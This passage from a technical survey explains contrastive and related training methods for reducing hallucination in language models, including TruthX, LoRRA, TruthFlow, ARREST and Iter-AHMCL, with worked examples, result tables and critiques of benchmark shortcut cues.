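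The loss compares activations from the language model's last layer, read at an end marker placed after the image or the caption. In plots of 200 images and their captions, training with only the easy negatives moved images and captions closer together, but true and hallucinated captions still overlapped. The true and hallucinated captions separated only when the negatives included the hallucinated ones.

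The main test was POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether a given object is in an image. The table shows the average F1, which combines precision and recall on the "yes" answers.

| Model | Original | Easy negatives only | With hallucinated captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 47.38 | 53.54 | 77.54 |
| LLaVA | 66.48 | 69.23 | 78.31 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 86.15 | 86.31 | 87.26 |

Before training, LLaVA answered "yes" to more than 99% of the questions on POPE. Half of the correct answers are "yes", so a model that always says "yes" gets an F1 of 66.7, and LLaVA's starting score should be read with that in mind. After training, it answered "yes" to about 48% of the questions. Its accuracy rose from about 50% to between 74% and 82%, depending on how the absent objects were chosen, so it did learn to tell present objects from absent ones. But LLaVA-1.5, which didn't have this fault, gained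 only about one point.

Jiang and colleagues kept the language model frozen at this stage. When they also trained it, LLaVA's score fell to 63.42, below where it started. They suspect poor data and the additional objective disturbed what the language model had learned.

### Recent successors

The errors GPT-4 invents may not be the ones another model would make. *Mitigating Object and Action Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Self-Augmented Contrastive Alignment* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) therefore has a video model produce its own false captions. At each step, the model must choose the most probable token outside a forbidden list of the objects and actions in the true caption, their synonyms and broader terms for them. The loss pulls the averaged features of the video towards those of the true caption and away from those of the false one. Further losses do the same for single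 objects and actions. A caption made this way may mention something that is in the video but missing from the reference caption, and training would then treat a true statement as a hallucination.

In *Trident*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem with preference training. When a model generates both answers in a pair, the "preferred" answer may not be better than the rejected one.

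Sarker, Sultan and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization*, trained on 2,000 items from a dataset in which people had corrected a model's answers. In the first stage of their method, INFUSE, the model writes its own answer, and the hidden state at the last token is the anchor. The corrected answer is the positive, and the rejected answers in the batch are the negatives. This stage also pulls each image's representation towards the average over 100 partly masked copies of the image. The second stage matches images with captions, using only the captions of other images as negatives.

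With LLaVA-1.6, the share of described objects that weren't in the image fell from 8.3% to 6.8% after the first stage and to 3.1% after the second. Direct preference optimisation on the same data lowered it to 6.3%. Somewhat surprisingly, most of the improvement came in the second stage, which used no hallucinated negatives. But that stage also trains the model to write the corrected answers, so the figures don't isolate the effect of either kind of negative. Scores on two general tests of visual question answering rose slightly.

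### Differences other than truth

If the false examples are also longer than the true ones, or worded differently, the model can learn that difference instead of truthfulness. Benchmarks that supply ready-made pairs have this problem. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six surface features of each answer, covering negation, hedging, length and variety of words, without showing it the question. On a two-option version of TruthfulQA, it separated true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.715. On HaluEval-QA the figure was 0.973, because the false answers average 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3. Aiersilan's probes reached 0.998 on HaluEval-QA, but much of that could be due to length.

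The two-option version of TruthfulQA was made to fix a weakness in the original multiple-choice version. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) had reported that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original with the question hidden. In the new version, negation is the strongest cue to which answer is true. According to the project's website, *judging by the cover*, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. This difference is partly legitimate, since "No" is often the right reply to a question about a misconception. But a vector that made a model say "No" more often could raise its score on such questions without making it more truthful elsewhere.

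Classifiers pick up these cues. The researchers used a language model to generate 131 questions in which the false answer has features typical of true ones, and checked them by hand. On these questions, a classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B and trained on TruthfulQA was right 26.7% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. After training on 476 pairs selected to weaken the cues, it was right 45.0% of the time. This is a large improvement but still no better than guessing, so removing six known features probably doesn't remove every misleading one.

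Length is harder to deal with when the answers are the model's own, because hallucinated answers tend to be longer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that length alone detected wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B with an average AUROC of 0.671 on three question-answering datasets. Semantic entropy, a much more elaborate method that measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, reached 0.773. *HalluCXR* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.782 for length in descriptions of chest X-rays. A detector can reasonably use length, but it is a poor target for steering because shortening an answer doesn't correct the facts in it.

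Researchers can control for length by testing a detector separately on answers of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) did this in four length bands, and its detector scored at least 0.955 in each. Researchers can also match lengths when they make the examples, as Jiang and colleagues did by asking GPT-4 to keep the caption's length the same. TruthX compares only tokens that occur in both the true and the false answer.

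Matching length doesn't remove every trace of who wrote the text. MedHallu, a medical benchmark, pairs conclusions from research papers with false answers written by a model. Word count alone separates them with an AUROC of 0.710, but Namjoo and colleagues' six features reach 0.821. A network might likewise separate GPT-4's captions from the originals partly by style. Style can't easily explain the gains on POPE, where the model is given an image and a question but no caption. Swapping one name for another from the same article, as in CLIFF, leaves fewer such traces but produces only one type of error.

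The same pairs can also be used without a contrastive loss. *Beyond Global Editing* (2026) takes accurate captions and versions altered by a model such as GPT-4, and computes the differences between their hidden states without training anything. The table lists the main contrasts used in trained and untrained methods.

| Contrast | Source of the false or negative side | What else may differ |
|---|---|---|
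| True and false answers | Benchmark authors write both | Negation, hedging, length |
| Truthful and untruthful instructions | The same question with an instruction to answer falsely | Obedience to the instruction |
| Known and unknown questions | Questions the model fails in most of several attempts | Popularity of the subject |
| Correct and incorrect samples | The model's own answers, checked against a reference | Length, difficulty of the question |
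| Accurate and hallucinated captions | Edits by GPT-4, human corrections, or the model's own forced errors | Style of the editor |

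## How does TruthX edit activations in a learned truthful space?

TruthX (2024) is the clearest example of a contrastive loss that acts on a language model's activations. It trains a much smaller network that takes an activation from the frozen model, changes the part related to truthfulness, and passes the result back. Zhang and colleagues trained this network to represent meaning and truthfulness separately so that its edits would not change the topic or the quality of the writing.

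### From answer pairs to activations

Training uses questions from TruthfulQA, each with one true and one false answer. One question is what some people can learn in their sleep, according to scientific evidence. The true answer is "People cannot learn in their sleep" and the false one is "People can learn languages in their sleep". Zhang and colleagues run the language model on the question with the true answer, then with the false answer, and record the output of every attention and feed-forward module at each token.

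TruthX keeps only the tokens that occur in both answers, here "People", "learn", "in", "their", "sleep" and the full stop. If it also kept "languages", the network could recognise the false answer by that word. These models read from left to right, so the activations for a shared token can differ only because of the words before it. The two activations at "People" are identical because no earlier word differs, so the network can learn nothing from them. At "learn", one activation follows "cannot" and the other follows "can". The network can therefore still use negation as a cue, and negation is one of the features that give away true answers in TruthfulQA.

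### Two encoders and a decoder

The added network is an autoencoder, which compresses its input into a shorter code and then tries to rebuild the input from the code. This one has two encoders. From an activation $x$ (4,096 numbers in Llama-2-7B), the truthful encoder computes a code $t$ and the semantic encoder computes a code $m$, each with 1,024 numbers:

$$t = \mathrm{TruthEnc}(x), \qquad m = \mathrm{SemEnc}(x)$$

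A decoder then combines the codes to rebuild the activation:

$$x' = \mathrm{Dec}(m + \mathrm{Attn}(m, t))$$

$\mathrm{Attn}$ is an attention step in which the semantic code affects how the truthful code enters the sum. The encoders and the decoder are two-layer networks with about 31 million weights in total, compared with 7 billion in the language model.

The truthful space is the space of possible codes $t$. One contrastive loss shapes this space and another shapes the semantic space. Write $L(a; P, N)$ for the contrastive loss with anchor $a$, positives $P$ and negatives $N$. Let $T^+$ and $T^-$ be the sets of truthful codes from true and false answers, and $M^+$ and $M^-$ the corresponding sets of semantic codes. The loss for the truthful space is

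$$L_{\text{truth}} = L(t^+; T^+, T^-) + L(t^-; T^-, T^+)$$

The two classes here are true and false answers, whatever the token or the question. The loss for the semantic space is

$$L_{\text{sem}} = L(m^+; m^-, M^+ \setminus m^+) + L(m^-; m^+, M^- \setminus m^-)$$

where the symbol $\setminus$ means "without". For the token "sleep" in the true answer, the only positive is "sleep" in the false answer, and the negatives are other tokens from true answers. The positive differs from the anchor in truthfulness, while the negatives share it. An encoder that stored truthfulness in $m$ would therefore increase this loss, so training drives truthfulness out of the semantic code.

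Two further losses train the decoder. The reconstruction loss is the mean squared difference between $x$ and $x'$. The swap loss, which Zhang and colleagues call the editing loss, exchanges the truthful codes of a pair and decodes the results:

$$L_{\text{edit}} = \mathrm{MSE}\big(x^-, \mathrm{Dec}(m^+ + \mathrm{Attn}(m^+, t^-))\big) + \mathrm{MSE}\big(x^+, \mathrm{Dec}(m^- + \mathrm{Attn}(m^-, t^+))\big)$$

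If the decoder receives the meaning of "sleep" from the true answer and the truthful code from the false one, it should produce the activation that "sleep" has in the false answer. Without this loss, the decoder would never be trained on a meaning combined with a truthful code from a different answer, and it receives a similar combination during editing. The full objective is the unweighted sum of the four losses.

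### A worked edit

After training, TruthX subtracts the average truthful code of the false answers from that of the true answers:

$$\delta = \overline{T^+} - \overline{T^-}$$

This is a difference in means, computed in the space that the contrastive loss has shaped instead of in the original activations. To turn it into an edit, TruthX decodes the current token twice, once with $\delta$ added to its truthful code and once with $\delta$ subtracted, and takes the difference:

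$$\Delta = \mathrm{Dec}(m + \mathrm{Attn}(m, t + \delta)) - \mathrm{Dec}(m + \mathrm{Attn}(m, t - \delta))$$

$$\hat{x} = x + \alpha\Delta$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit.

This two-dimensional example uses invented numbers, replaces the attention step with addition, and uses a decoder that only sets negative numbers to zero. The average truthful code is (0.5, 0.4) for true answers and (−0.3, −0.2) for false ones, so $\delta$ is (0.8, 0.6). The current token has the activation $x$ = (0.7, 0.6), the truthful code $t$ = (0.1, −0.3) and the semantic code $m$ = (0.5, 1.0).

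- With $\delta$ added, the codes sum to (1.4, 1.3), which the decoder leaves unchanged.
- With $\delta$ subtracted, they sum to (−0.2, 0.1), which the decoder turns into (0, 0.1).
- The difference $\Delta$ is (1.4, 1.2), so at strength 1 the edited activation is (2.1, 1.8).

A token with the same truthful code but the semantic code (1.5, 1.0) would get a different edit, (1.6, 1.2), because the decoder would have no negative number to remove. So the change to the activation depends on what the token means, even though $\delta$ is the same for every token. An ordinary steering vector instead adds the same numbers to every token's activation.

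The example also shows why TruthX subtracts one decoding from another. Decoding the unedited codes gives (0.6, 0.7), which differs slightly from the original activation. If TruthX put decoded activations back into the model, it would introduce such errors at every edited module. Adding only the difference between the two decodings to $x$ preserves everything in $x$ that the autoencoder failed to capture.

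TruthX edits only ten of the 64 modules in a 32-layer model. Zhang and colleagues choose the ten where a probe most accurately classifies tokens as truthful or untruthful. The probe compares a token's truthful code with the average for each class and picks the class with the higher cosine similarity. In the example, $t$ is closer to the average for false answers, so the probe would classify the token as untruthful. Accuracy is highest in roughly layers 10 to 20, where it reaches about 90% in some modules, and is about the same for attention and feed-forward modules.

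### Results on TruthfulQA

Zhang and colleagues used two-fold validation, training on half of the 817 questions and testing on the other half, then swapping the halves. They also set aside a quarter of each training half to choose the settings, which left about 300 questions to train on.

TruthX raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's MC1 from 34.64% to 54.22%, so the best answer came first on about 160 more questions. MC2 rose from 51.31% to 73.90%, and True\*Info from 31.90% to 65.45%. In the same comparison, ITI left MC1 at 34.64% and raised True\*Info only to 32.44%. Truth Forest, an extension of ITI that uses several directions at right angles to each other, reached an MC1 of 36.70% and a True\*Info of 54.56%.

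TruthX used an editing strength of 4.5 for multiple choice (MC1) and 1.0 when the model wrote its own answers (True\*Info), so no single edited model achieved both scores.

The number of modules edited mattered more than the editing strength. At strength 1.0, True\*Info was 35.66% with one edited module, 62.72% with five and 65.45% with ten. With ten modules, a strength of 0.1 gave 51.70%. The size of the codes made less difference. Compared with the default of 1,024 numbers, codes of 512 gave a slightly higher True\*Info of 67.33% and a slightly lower MC1 of 53.12%.

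TruthX also needs little data. With 30 training questions and 10 for validation, True\*Info averaged 63.77% over three runs, compared with 65.78% with the full 408. Thirty questions can't teach the facts needed to answer several hundred others, so the network must be learning something general, which could be truthfulness itself or a way of answering that suits this benchmark.

The answers suggest it is partly the second. When asked what happens if you find a penny and pick it up, the edited model replies that "you will not receive any money or other benefit", then explains that a penny is worth one cent. When asked which UFO report later proved to involve aliens, the unedited model lists famous cases such as Roswell. The edited model's answer, in Zhang and colleagues' code repository, denies that there is any widely accepted evidence involving "aliens or any other living organisms". That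 answer is better, although its denial is too broad. The edited model also says that veins look blue because they contain oxygenated blood, which "has a blue color". Blood is never blue, and the blood in most veins is low in oxygen.

Reversing the edit makes the model produce fantasy more often than ordinary misconceptions. Its answers include claims that veins are "secretly powered by unicorns" and that a time-travelling dragon invented fortune cookies. Yet the false answers in the training data were common errors, such as the belief that a penny brings good luck. The learned direction may therefore make answers more sober as well as more truthful, and a sober tone would help on a benchmark full of superstitions and conspiracy theories. Tone probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because the true and false options in the multiple-choice version are mostly plain statements.

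### What the controls establish

The table shows how MC1 changed when Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the method or moved the truthful code in other directions.

| Variant | MC1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, no edit | 34.64 |
| Full TruthX | 54.22 |
| No contrastive losses | 34.64 |
| No swap loss | 45.41 |
| No semantic space | 43.70 |
| Addition instead of the attention step | 44.19 |
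| All answer tokens, not only shared ones | 41.62 |
| Reversed direction | 15.54 |
| Random direction (average of five) | 35.04 |
| Direction at right angles to $\delta$ (average of five) | 34.88 |
| Direction from the semantic space | 34.64 |

Removing the contrastive losses eliminated the whole gain, while each of the other removals reduced it by 9 to 13 points. MC2 was also almost the same as without any edit (51.29% compared with 51.31%), so the edit had probably shrunk to nearly nothing. The network still trained on swaps, and TruthX could still compute the two averages. But without a loss to separate the classes, the averages may have been too close together to give a useful direction.

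The contrastive losses are thus necessary to this design, but they may not be the only way to get the gain. A direct test would compute the plain difference in means from the same shared tokens and add it to the same ten modules. The comparison with ITI can't replace that test, because ITI edits only attention heads and TruthX also edits feed-forward modules. Zhang and colleagues also removed both contrastive losses at once, so it's unclear how much each contributes.

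The learned direction specifically affects how the model ranks true and false answers. In control tests, random directions changed MC1 by less than half a point, so the improvement doesn't come merely from passing activations through the autoencoder, or from any disturbance making the model less prone to popular errors. Reversing the edit lowered MC1 by 19 points, almost exactly as much as the normal edit raised it.

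The random and right-angle controls are weaker than they seem. They are nearly the same test, because a random direction in a 1,024-dimensional space is almost always close to right angles with $\delta$. The decoder may also respond much less to directions that varied little in training, which would make the random edits smaller than TruthX's as well as different in direction. Random edits to the activations with the same length as $\Delta$ would be a stricter control.

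None of the controls can show that the direction represents truth rather than some feature that correlates with true answers in TruthfulQA. If $\delta$ partly represented negation or caution, adding it would still raise the score, reversing it would still lower it, and random directions would still have no effect. The two folds contain different questions, but both come from TruthfulQA and share its patterns, so only tests on other material can distinguish between these possibilities.

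### Thirteen models

Zhang and colleagues trained an editor for each of 13 models, all from 2023. The table gives the scores before and after editing.

| Model | True\*Info (%) | MC1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-1-7B | 17.44 → 43.71 | 28.27 → 48.96 |
| Alpaca-7B | 15.25 → 47.08 | 31.82 → 42.23 |
| Llama-2-7B | 21.23 → 51.10 | 31.82 → 49.94 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 31.90 → 65.45 | 34.64 → 54.22 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 40.75 → 67.24 | 34.76 → 54.59 |
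| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 29.59 → 58.64 | 36.11 → 50.67 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 28.38 → 36.55 | 32.44 → 52.88 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 32.03 → 57.17 | 38.68 → 48.23 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 38.70 → 63.26 | 52.26 → 56.43 |
| Baichuan2-7B-Base | 27.17 → 33.08 | 28.52 → 51.29 |
| Baichuan2-7B-Chat | 32.04 → 36.24 | 36.47 → 50.43 |
| ChatGLM3-6B-Base | 25.67 → 56.65 | 31.09 → 41.49 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 29.69 → 31.94 | 29.62 → 36.11 |

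Every score rose, by an average of 21 points for True\*Info and 15 for MC1, but the gains varied widely. Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model used in most of the analyses, had the largest True\*Info gain of all 13 models. ChatGLM3-6B gained only 2 points.

A large gain on one measure often came with a small gain on the other. Baichuan2-7B-Base had the largest increase in MC1, nearly 23 points, but its True\*Info rose by less than 6 because its answers became much less informative. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 gained only 4 points in MC1, from 52.26%, but about 25 in True\*Info. Its MC1 gain may have been small because its ordinary training had already corrected many of the same errors, but one model is weak evidence for that, especially since its True\*Info rose so much.

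Zhang and colleagues also applied the editor trained on one model to other models. This worked when the two models came from the same pretrained model. Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat are both fine-tuned from Llama-2, and Vicuna's MC1 was 49.57% with Llama-2-Chat's editor and 50.67% with its own. Vicuna's editor raised Llama-2-Chat's MC1 to 47.49%. Fine-tuning seems to leave the relevant directions mostly unchanged, so one editor can work on several models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model.

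Transfer between model families mostly hurt performance. The editor from Baichuan2-Chat cut Llama-2-Chat's MC1 from 34.64% to 6.24%, well below the 15.54% that resulted from reversing Llama-2-Chat's own editing direction. The editor from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 cut it to 9.30%. Activations in these models all have 4,096 numbers, but what those numbers represent differs between pretraining runs, so an encoder trained on one family doesn't correctly encode the activations of another.

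Misreading alone would explain scores near chance, and many of the transfers between families scored between 22% and 26%, roughly what guessing among four or five options would give. But a score of 6.24% means that the edited model systematically selected false answers. The random directions in Llama-2-Chat's own truthful space did not have this effect, so an editor that doesn't fit the model is much more dangerous than one that points in an arbitrary direction.

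### The same design for logical fallacies

The Logic Control Framework (2025) has almost the same architecture as TruthX. Wu, Bu and colleagues, in *Content-free Logical Modification of Large Language Model*, replace the truthful space with a logic space and the semantic space with a content space. They aim to prevent conclusions that don't follow from their premises, rather than false statements of fact.

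The logic space has a contrastive loss whose two classes are valid conclusions and fallacies. Unlike TruthX's loss, it takes a separate logarithm for each positive and averages the results, which is closer to the version that worked better in Khosla and colleagues' image experiments. The content space has no contrastive loss and relies on the swap loss to keep logic out.

The framework also edits activations differently. It decodes once, with the valid direction added, and moves the activation a fixed distance towards the result. In the two-dimensional example, the decoded point would be (1.4, 1.3). With a fixed distance of half a unit, the activation would move from (0.7, 0.6) to about (1.05, 0.95). Fixing the distance prevents very large edits, but the decoded point includes the autoencoder's reconstruction errors, which TruthX's subtraction largely removes.

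Wu and colleagues trained on 540 fallacies from an existing dataset and 540 valid conclusions that GPT-3.5 wrote and people revised. When Llama-2-7B-Chat had to pick the valid conclusion from four options, its accuracy rose from 51.47% to 75.00%. Without the contrastive loss, accuracy stayed at 51.47%, the same pattern as in TruthX.

The result was quite different when the model wrote its own conclusions. A judge model trained to recognise the dataset's 12 kinds of fallacy rated 58.84% of these conclusions valid before editing and 96.56% after. Without the contrastive loss, the figure after editing was still about 94%, so most of the gain didn't depend on that loss. The gain was much smaller with GPT-4 as the judge, from 70.58% to 83.82%, while ordinary fine-tuning reached 79.90%.

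Some of the gain may come from hedging, which makes a conclusion harder to fault. Given the premise that many people think the garden needs watering, the edited model concludes that it "may need watering" but that this isn't certain. That avoids the fallacy of trusting the majority. But when the premises include gardeners saying that flowers don't stay open forever, an edited model answers that this "may not be universally true", which casts doubt on a plainly correct claim.

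### Edits predicted from the question

TruthX moves every truthful code in the same direction. In *TruthFlow*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025) question whether one direction can suit all queries. For each query, they computed the difference between the average activation of a correct answer in a middle layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat and that of an incorrect answer. Most of these differences pointed in roughly the same direction, but some pointed elsewhere or against it.

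TruthFlow therefore trains a network to predict the difference $d$ for a question from $h$, the activation at the question's last token. It uses flow matching, a technique from image generation that learns to move points gradually from one distribution to another. Training picks a random time $s$ between 0 and 1, computes the point $z_s = (1-s)h + sd$ on the straight line from $h$ to $d$, and minimises

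$$\left\lVert (d - h) - v(s, z_s) \right\rVert^2$$

where $v$ is the velocity that the network predicts at that point. If $h$ is (2, 0) and $d$ is (0, 1), the correct velocity is (−2, 1) all along the line, and following it for one unit of time leads from $h$ to $d$. For a new question, TruthFlow starts at $h$ and follows the predicted velocities to obtain an estimate of $d$. It adds a multiple of this estimate to every token's activation at one layer.

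This loss is a regression loss, not a contrastive one. It compares a prediction with a target and does not push true and false examples apart. The contrast between answers comes only from the subtraction that produces each $d$.

Before adding the estimate, TruthFlow keeps only the part that lies along the 10 to 20 directions that account for most of the differences in the training set. This step turns out to be crucial. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, True\*Info was 47.97% without intervention, 48.18% with the raw estimate and 61.15% after the restriction. For Gemma-2-9B, the figures were 58.33%, 64.68% and 73.35%. (GPT-4 judged these answers, so they aren't comparable with Zhang and colleagues' scores.)

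Wang and colleagues attribute the success to using vectors specific to each question, but the restriction removes much of what is specific to each question and keeps what many questions share. Testing a fixed vector under the same restriction would show how much the predictions add. The criticism of universal vectors applies less directly to TruthX than to ITI, since TruthX's fixed direction leads to different edits for different tokens.

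### Training against a discriminator

Dasgupta, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *ARREST*, use a generator, a network that converts the activations of a failing model into those of a better-behaved one. For hallucination, the starting point is the model's activation when it has only the question, and the target is its activation when the prompt also contains the correct answer. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell converted activations from real targets, and the generator learns to fool it. The generator minimises

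$$L_G = \mathbb{E}\left[\log(1 - D(G(h)))\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left\lVert G(h) - \hat{h} \right\rVert^2$$

where $G$ is the generator, $D$ is the discriminator's estimate that an activation is a real target, $\hat{h}$ is the target for $h$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term makes the converted activations look like targets in general, and the second brings each one close to its own target. As in TruthX, a probe selects where to intervene, though ARREST edits a single layer.

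The hallucination loss is adversarial rather than contrastive, because it has no false examples to push away from. Dasgupta and colleagues left them out because, they said, checking false answers would take too long. That reason is weaker for TruthfulQA, one of their four benchmarks, which comes with false answers. The choice of target is also a difficulty, because for a new question the generator has no access to the answer that the prompt would have contained. It can learn what activations generally look like when an answer is available, which might help the model use a fact it has stored, but could also just make the model more confident.

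ARREST has a contrastive version for safety. Its positives are activations from prompts that lead the model to refuse a harmful request, and its negatives are activations from prompts that trick it into complying. The triplet loss falls to zero once the converted activation is closer to the positive than to the negative by a set margin. Until then, each training step moves the converted activation in the direction from the negative to the positive, much as a steering vector would.

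Dasgupta and colleagues compared the two versions on four models and four sets of harmful requests. The contrastive version had the lower rate of successful attacks in 13 of the 16 cases. On the MaliciousInstruct requests, for example, the rate for Llama-2-7B fell from 30% to 19%. This is some evidence that negatives help an editor of this kind. However, the contrastive version also learned from additional prompts, and refusing a request doesn't require the model to know any particular fact.

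## How can the contrast be trained into the model's weights?

TruthX leaves the language model unchanged and runs extra networks alongside it for every token. The alternative is to train the model to produce the shifted activations itself, so that it runs at its normal speed. Most methods of this kind use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix and learns a correction to it as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 correction has about 65,500 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Developers can add the correction to the original weights when training ends.

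### LoRRA

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan et al., 2023) introduces low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA). LoRRA trains on ordinary instructions and responses from the Alpaca dataset, which has no labels for truth. The original model reads each instruction three times with the same response: once unchanged ($x$), once with "Give a truthful answer" added to the instruction ($x^+$), and once with "Give an untruthful answer" added ($x^-$).

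Write $h_\ell$ for the original model's activations at layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ for those of the model with its adapters. The loss is

$$L = \sum_\ell \left\lVert m\left(h'_\ell(x) - \left[h_\ell(x) + \alpha\left(h_\ell(x^+) - h_\ell(x^-)\right)\right]\right)\right\rVert_2$$

where $m$ removes every position before the response and $\alpha$ sets the size of the shift. The part in square brackets is a fixed target, so the adapted model learns to produce, without any added instruction, activations that the original would have only if someone steered it.

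Zou and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 5, so the target exaggerates the difference between the truthful and untruthful activations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an activation is (1.0, 2.0) without an instruction, (1.1, 2.1) with the truthful one and (0.9, 2.2) with the untruthful one. The difference between the last two is (0.2, −0.1), and adding five times that to the original activation gives a target of (2.0, 1.5). The target is about eight times as far from the original activation as the truthful instruction alone would move it. This may be why LoRRA raises the model's TruthfulQA score, even though Zou and colleagues found that simply telling the model to be truthful does not.

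LoRRA's loss is not contrastive in the strict sense. Like TruthFlow's, it is a regression loss, and the untruthful instruction enters only through the subtraction that produces the target. (One survey, *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), describes the target as a single direction extracted from all the differences. The original algorithm allows for such a direction, but Zou and colleagues gave it a weight of zero here and used each example's own difference.)

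Training took only 40 to 80 steps of 16 examples each. The table compares Llama-2-Chat's MC1 scores under LoRRA and under two methods of steering the frozen model.

| Method | 7B (%) | 13B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| One fixed vector for all inputs | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| Difference recomputed for each input | 47.9 | 54.0 |
| LoRRA | 42.3 | 47.5 |

Recomputing the difference works best, but it takes more than three times the computation for every answer. LoRRA achieves about two thirds of the same gain with almost no extra computation. It also does much better than the fixed vector on the 7B model, which suggests that the adapters learn a shift that depends on the input.

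LoRRA's training used no TruthfulQA questions, and Zou and colleagues chose the checkpoint (a saved stage of training) using ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. LoRRA's gain of about 11 points is therefore better evidence of general learning than a similar gain from a method trained on half of TruthfulQA. Because both conditions use the same response, the difference between them can't reflect the length or wording of the answers. It can still reflect obedience to an instruction to lie, the problem Long and colleagues' experiments raised.

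LoRRA's results don't include a control with a random target. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) includes one for a related method, which trains a model's weights towards activations with a truth vector added. Training with the truth vector raised scores on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions by an average of 6.6 points for both Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B, while training with a random vector raised them by only 0.1 and 0.4 points. So the gain depends on the vector's direction and not just on the training, although the truth vector came from the half of TruthfulQA not used for testing.

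Large shifts can also make a model's text degenerate, and nothing in LoRRA's loss directly protects the output. *Representation Tuning* (2024) adds a loss on the output tokens that keeps the text coherent. This loss is weaker than the main one, which rises from 0 to a cap of 0.5 as an activation turns from the honesty direction to the opposite one.

Training a steering effect into the weights doesn't always reproduce it exactly. A change to a module's weights alters only what that module adds to the residual stream, while a steering edit made after the addition acts on the whole sum. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) shows that weight updates and steering edits can therefore express different functions, and reports that training both together gave better results than the best achieved by either alone.

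### Attraction and repulsion in Iter-AHMCL

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Iter-AHMCL*, add explicit attraction and repulsion to this scheme. (They are a different team from the Wu and colleagues who developed the Logic Control Framework.) The method has five steps:

1. Make triples. Each contains an instruction and response as they stand ($T$), a copy with a request for a truthful answer ($T^+$), and a copy with a request for an untruthful one ($T^-$).
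2. Train a positive guidance model $M^+$, a version of the language model with its own LoRA adapter, which should hallucinate less.
3. Train a negative guidance model $M^-$, which should hallucinate more.
4. Train the main model $M$ so that its activations for $T$ move towards those of $M^+$ for $T^+$ and away from those of $M^-$ for $T^-$.
5. Test the main model's checkpoints on TruthfulQA, make the best one the new $M^+$, and repeat step 4. The negative model stays the same throughout.

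The loss for the positive guidance model is

$$L_1 = \lVert M(T^+) - M(T^-)\rVert + \alpha\lVert M(T) - M(T^+)\rVert - \beta\lVert M(T) - M(T^-)\rVert$$

where $M(T)$ stands for the activations at the chosen layers. The second term attracts and the third repels, with weights of 10 and 1. In step 4, the activations of the two guidance models replace $M(T^+)$ and $M(T^-)$ in these two terms:

$$L_{MG} = \lVert M(T^+) - M(T^-)\rVert + \alpha\lVert M(T) - M^+(T^+)\rVert - \beta\lVert M(T) - M^-(T^-)\rVert$$

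This fits the strict definition of a contrastive loss better than LoRRA's loss does, because training pulls each activation towards a positive example and pushes it away from a negative one. But both examples contain the same response, so the contrast is between two instructions rather than between a true answer and a hallucinated one.

Wu and colleagues call the first term the LoRRA loss, but unlike the loss that Zou and colleagues used, it has no shifted target. Minimising it would bring the activations for the two instructions closer together, whereas a contrastive method should move them apart. If the activations in that term come from a frozen model, the term is constant and has no effect on training.

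### What repulsion can do

A loss that rewards distance could in principle fall for ever, as training pushed activations further and further from the negative. The triangle inequality shows when this can't happen. Let $h$ be the activation being trained, $p$ the fixed positive target and $n$ the fixed negative one. The distance from $h$ to $n$ is at most the distance from $h$ to $p$ plus the distance from $p$ to $n$, so

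$$\alpha\lVert h-p\rVert - \beta\lVert h-n\rVert \;\ge\; (\alpha-\beta)\lVert h-p\rVert - \beta\lVert p-n\rVert$$

If $\alpha$ is at least as large as $\beta$, the first term on the right can't be negative, and the whole expression never falls below $-\beta\lVert p-n\rVert$. Weights of 10 and 1 meet this condition.

Unfortunately, when $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, the expression also reaches its minimum only at $h = p$, where it would be without any repulsion. Suppose the targets are 4 units apart. At the positive target, the expression is 10 × 0 − 4 = −4. One unit further from the negative target, it is 10 − 5 = 5, so moving past the positive target raises the expression. The negative target can therefore affect the result only because a small adapter can't hit thousands of targets at once and has to compromise between them. With squared distances, the minimum would lie beyond the positive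 target by a ninth of the distance between the two.

If the weights are swapped, the expression no longer has a lower bound. With weights of 1 and 10, it is −40 at the positive target and −940 at a point 100 units beyond it, and it keeps falling with distance. Wu and colleagues describe the negative guidance model's training in two ways. In their method section, they reverse the signs, so that the truthful activations repel and the untruthful ones attract. In their account of the experiments, they keep the signs and swap the weights. With the weights swapped, the loss has no minimum, and the "negative" model moves away from the untruthful activations even more strongly than the positive one does.

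### Results of Iter-AHMCL

Wu and colleagues report that MC1 rose from 0.3185 to 0.5128 for LLaMA2, from 0.2807 to 0.3145 for Alpaca, and from 0.2166 to 0.2705 for LLaMA3, all models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table shows these figures with the scores after each round.

| Stage | LLaMA2 | Alpaca | LLaMA3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, in the main comparison | 0.3185 | 0.2807 | 0.2166 |
| Untrained, in the table of rounds | 0.3145 | 0.2007 | 0.2166 |
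| LoRRA | 0.4736 | 0.2337 | 0.2680 |
| Round 1 | 0.4736 | 0.2447 | 0.2582 |
| Round 2 | 0.4810 | 0.2509 | 0.2680 |
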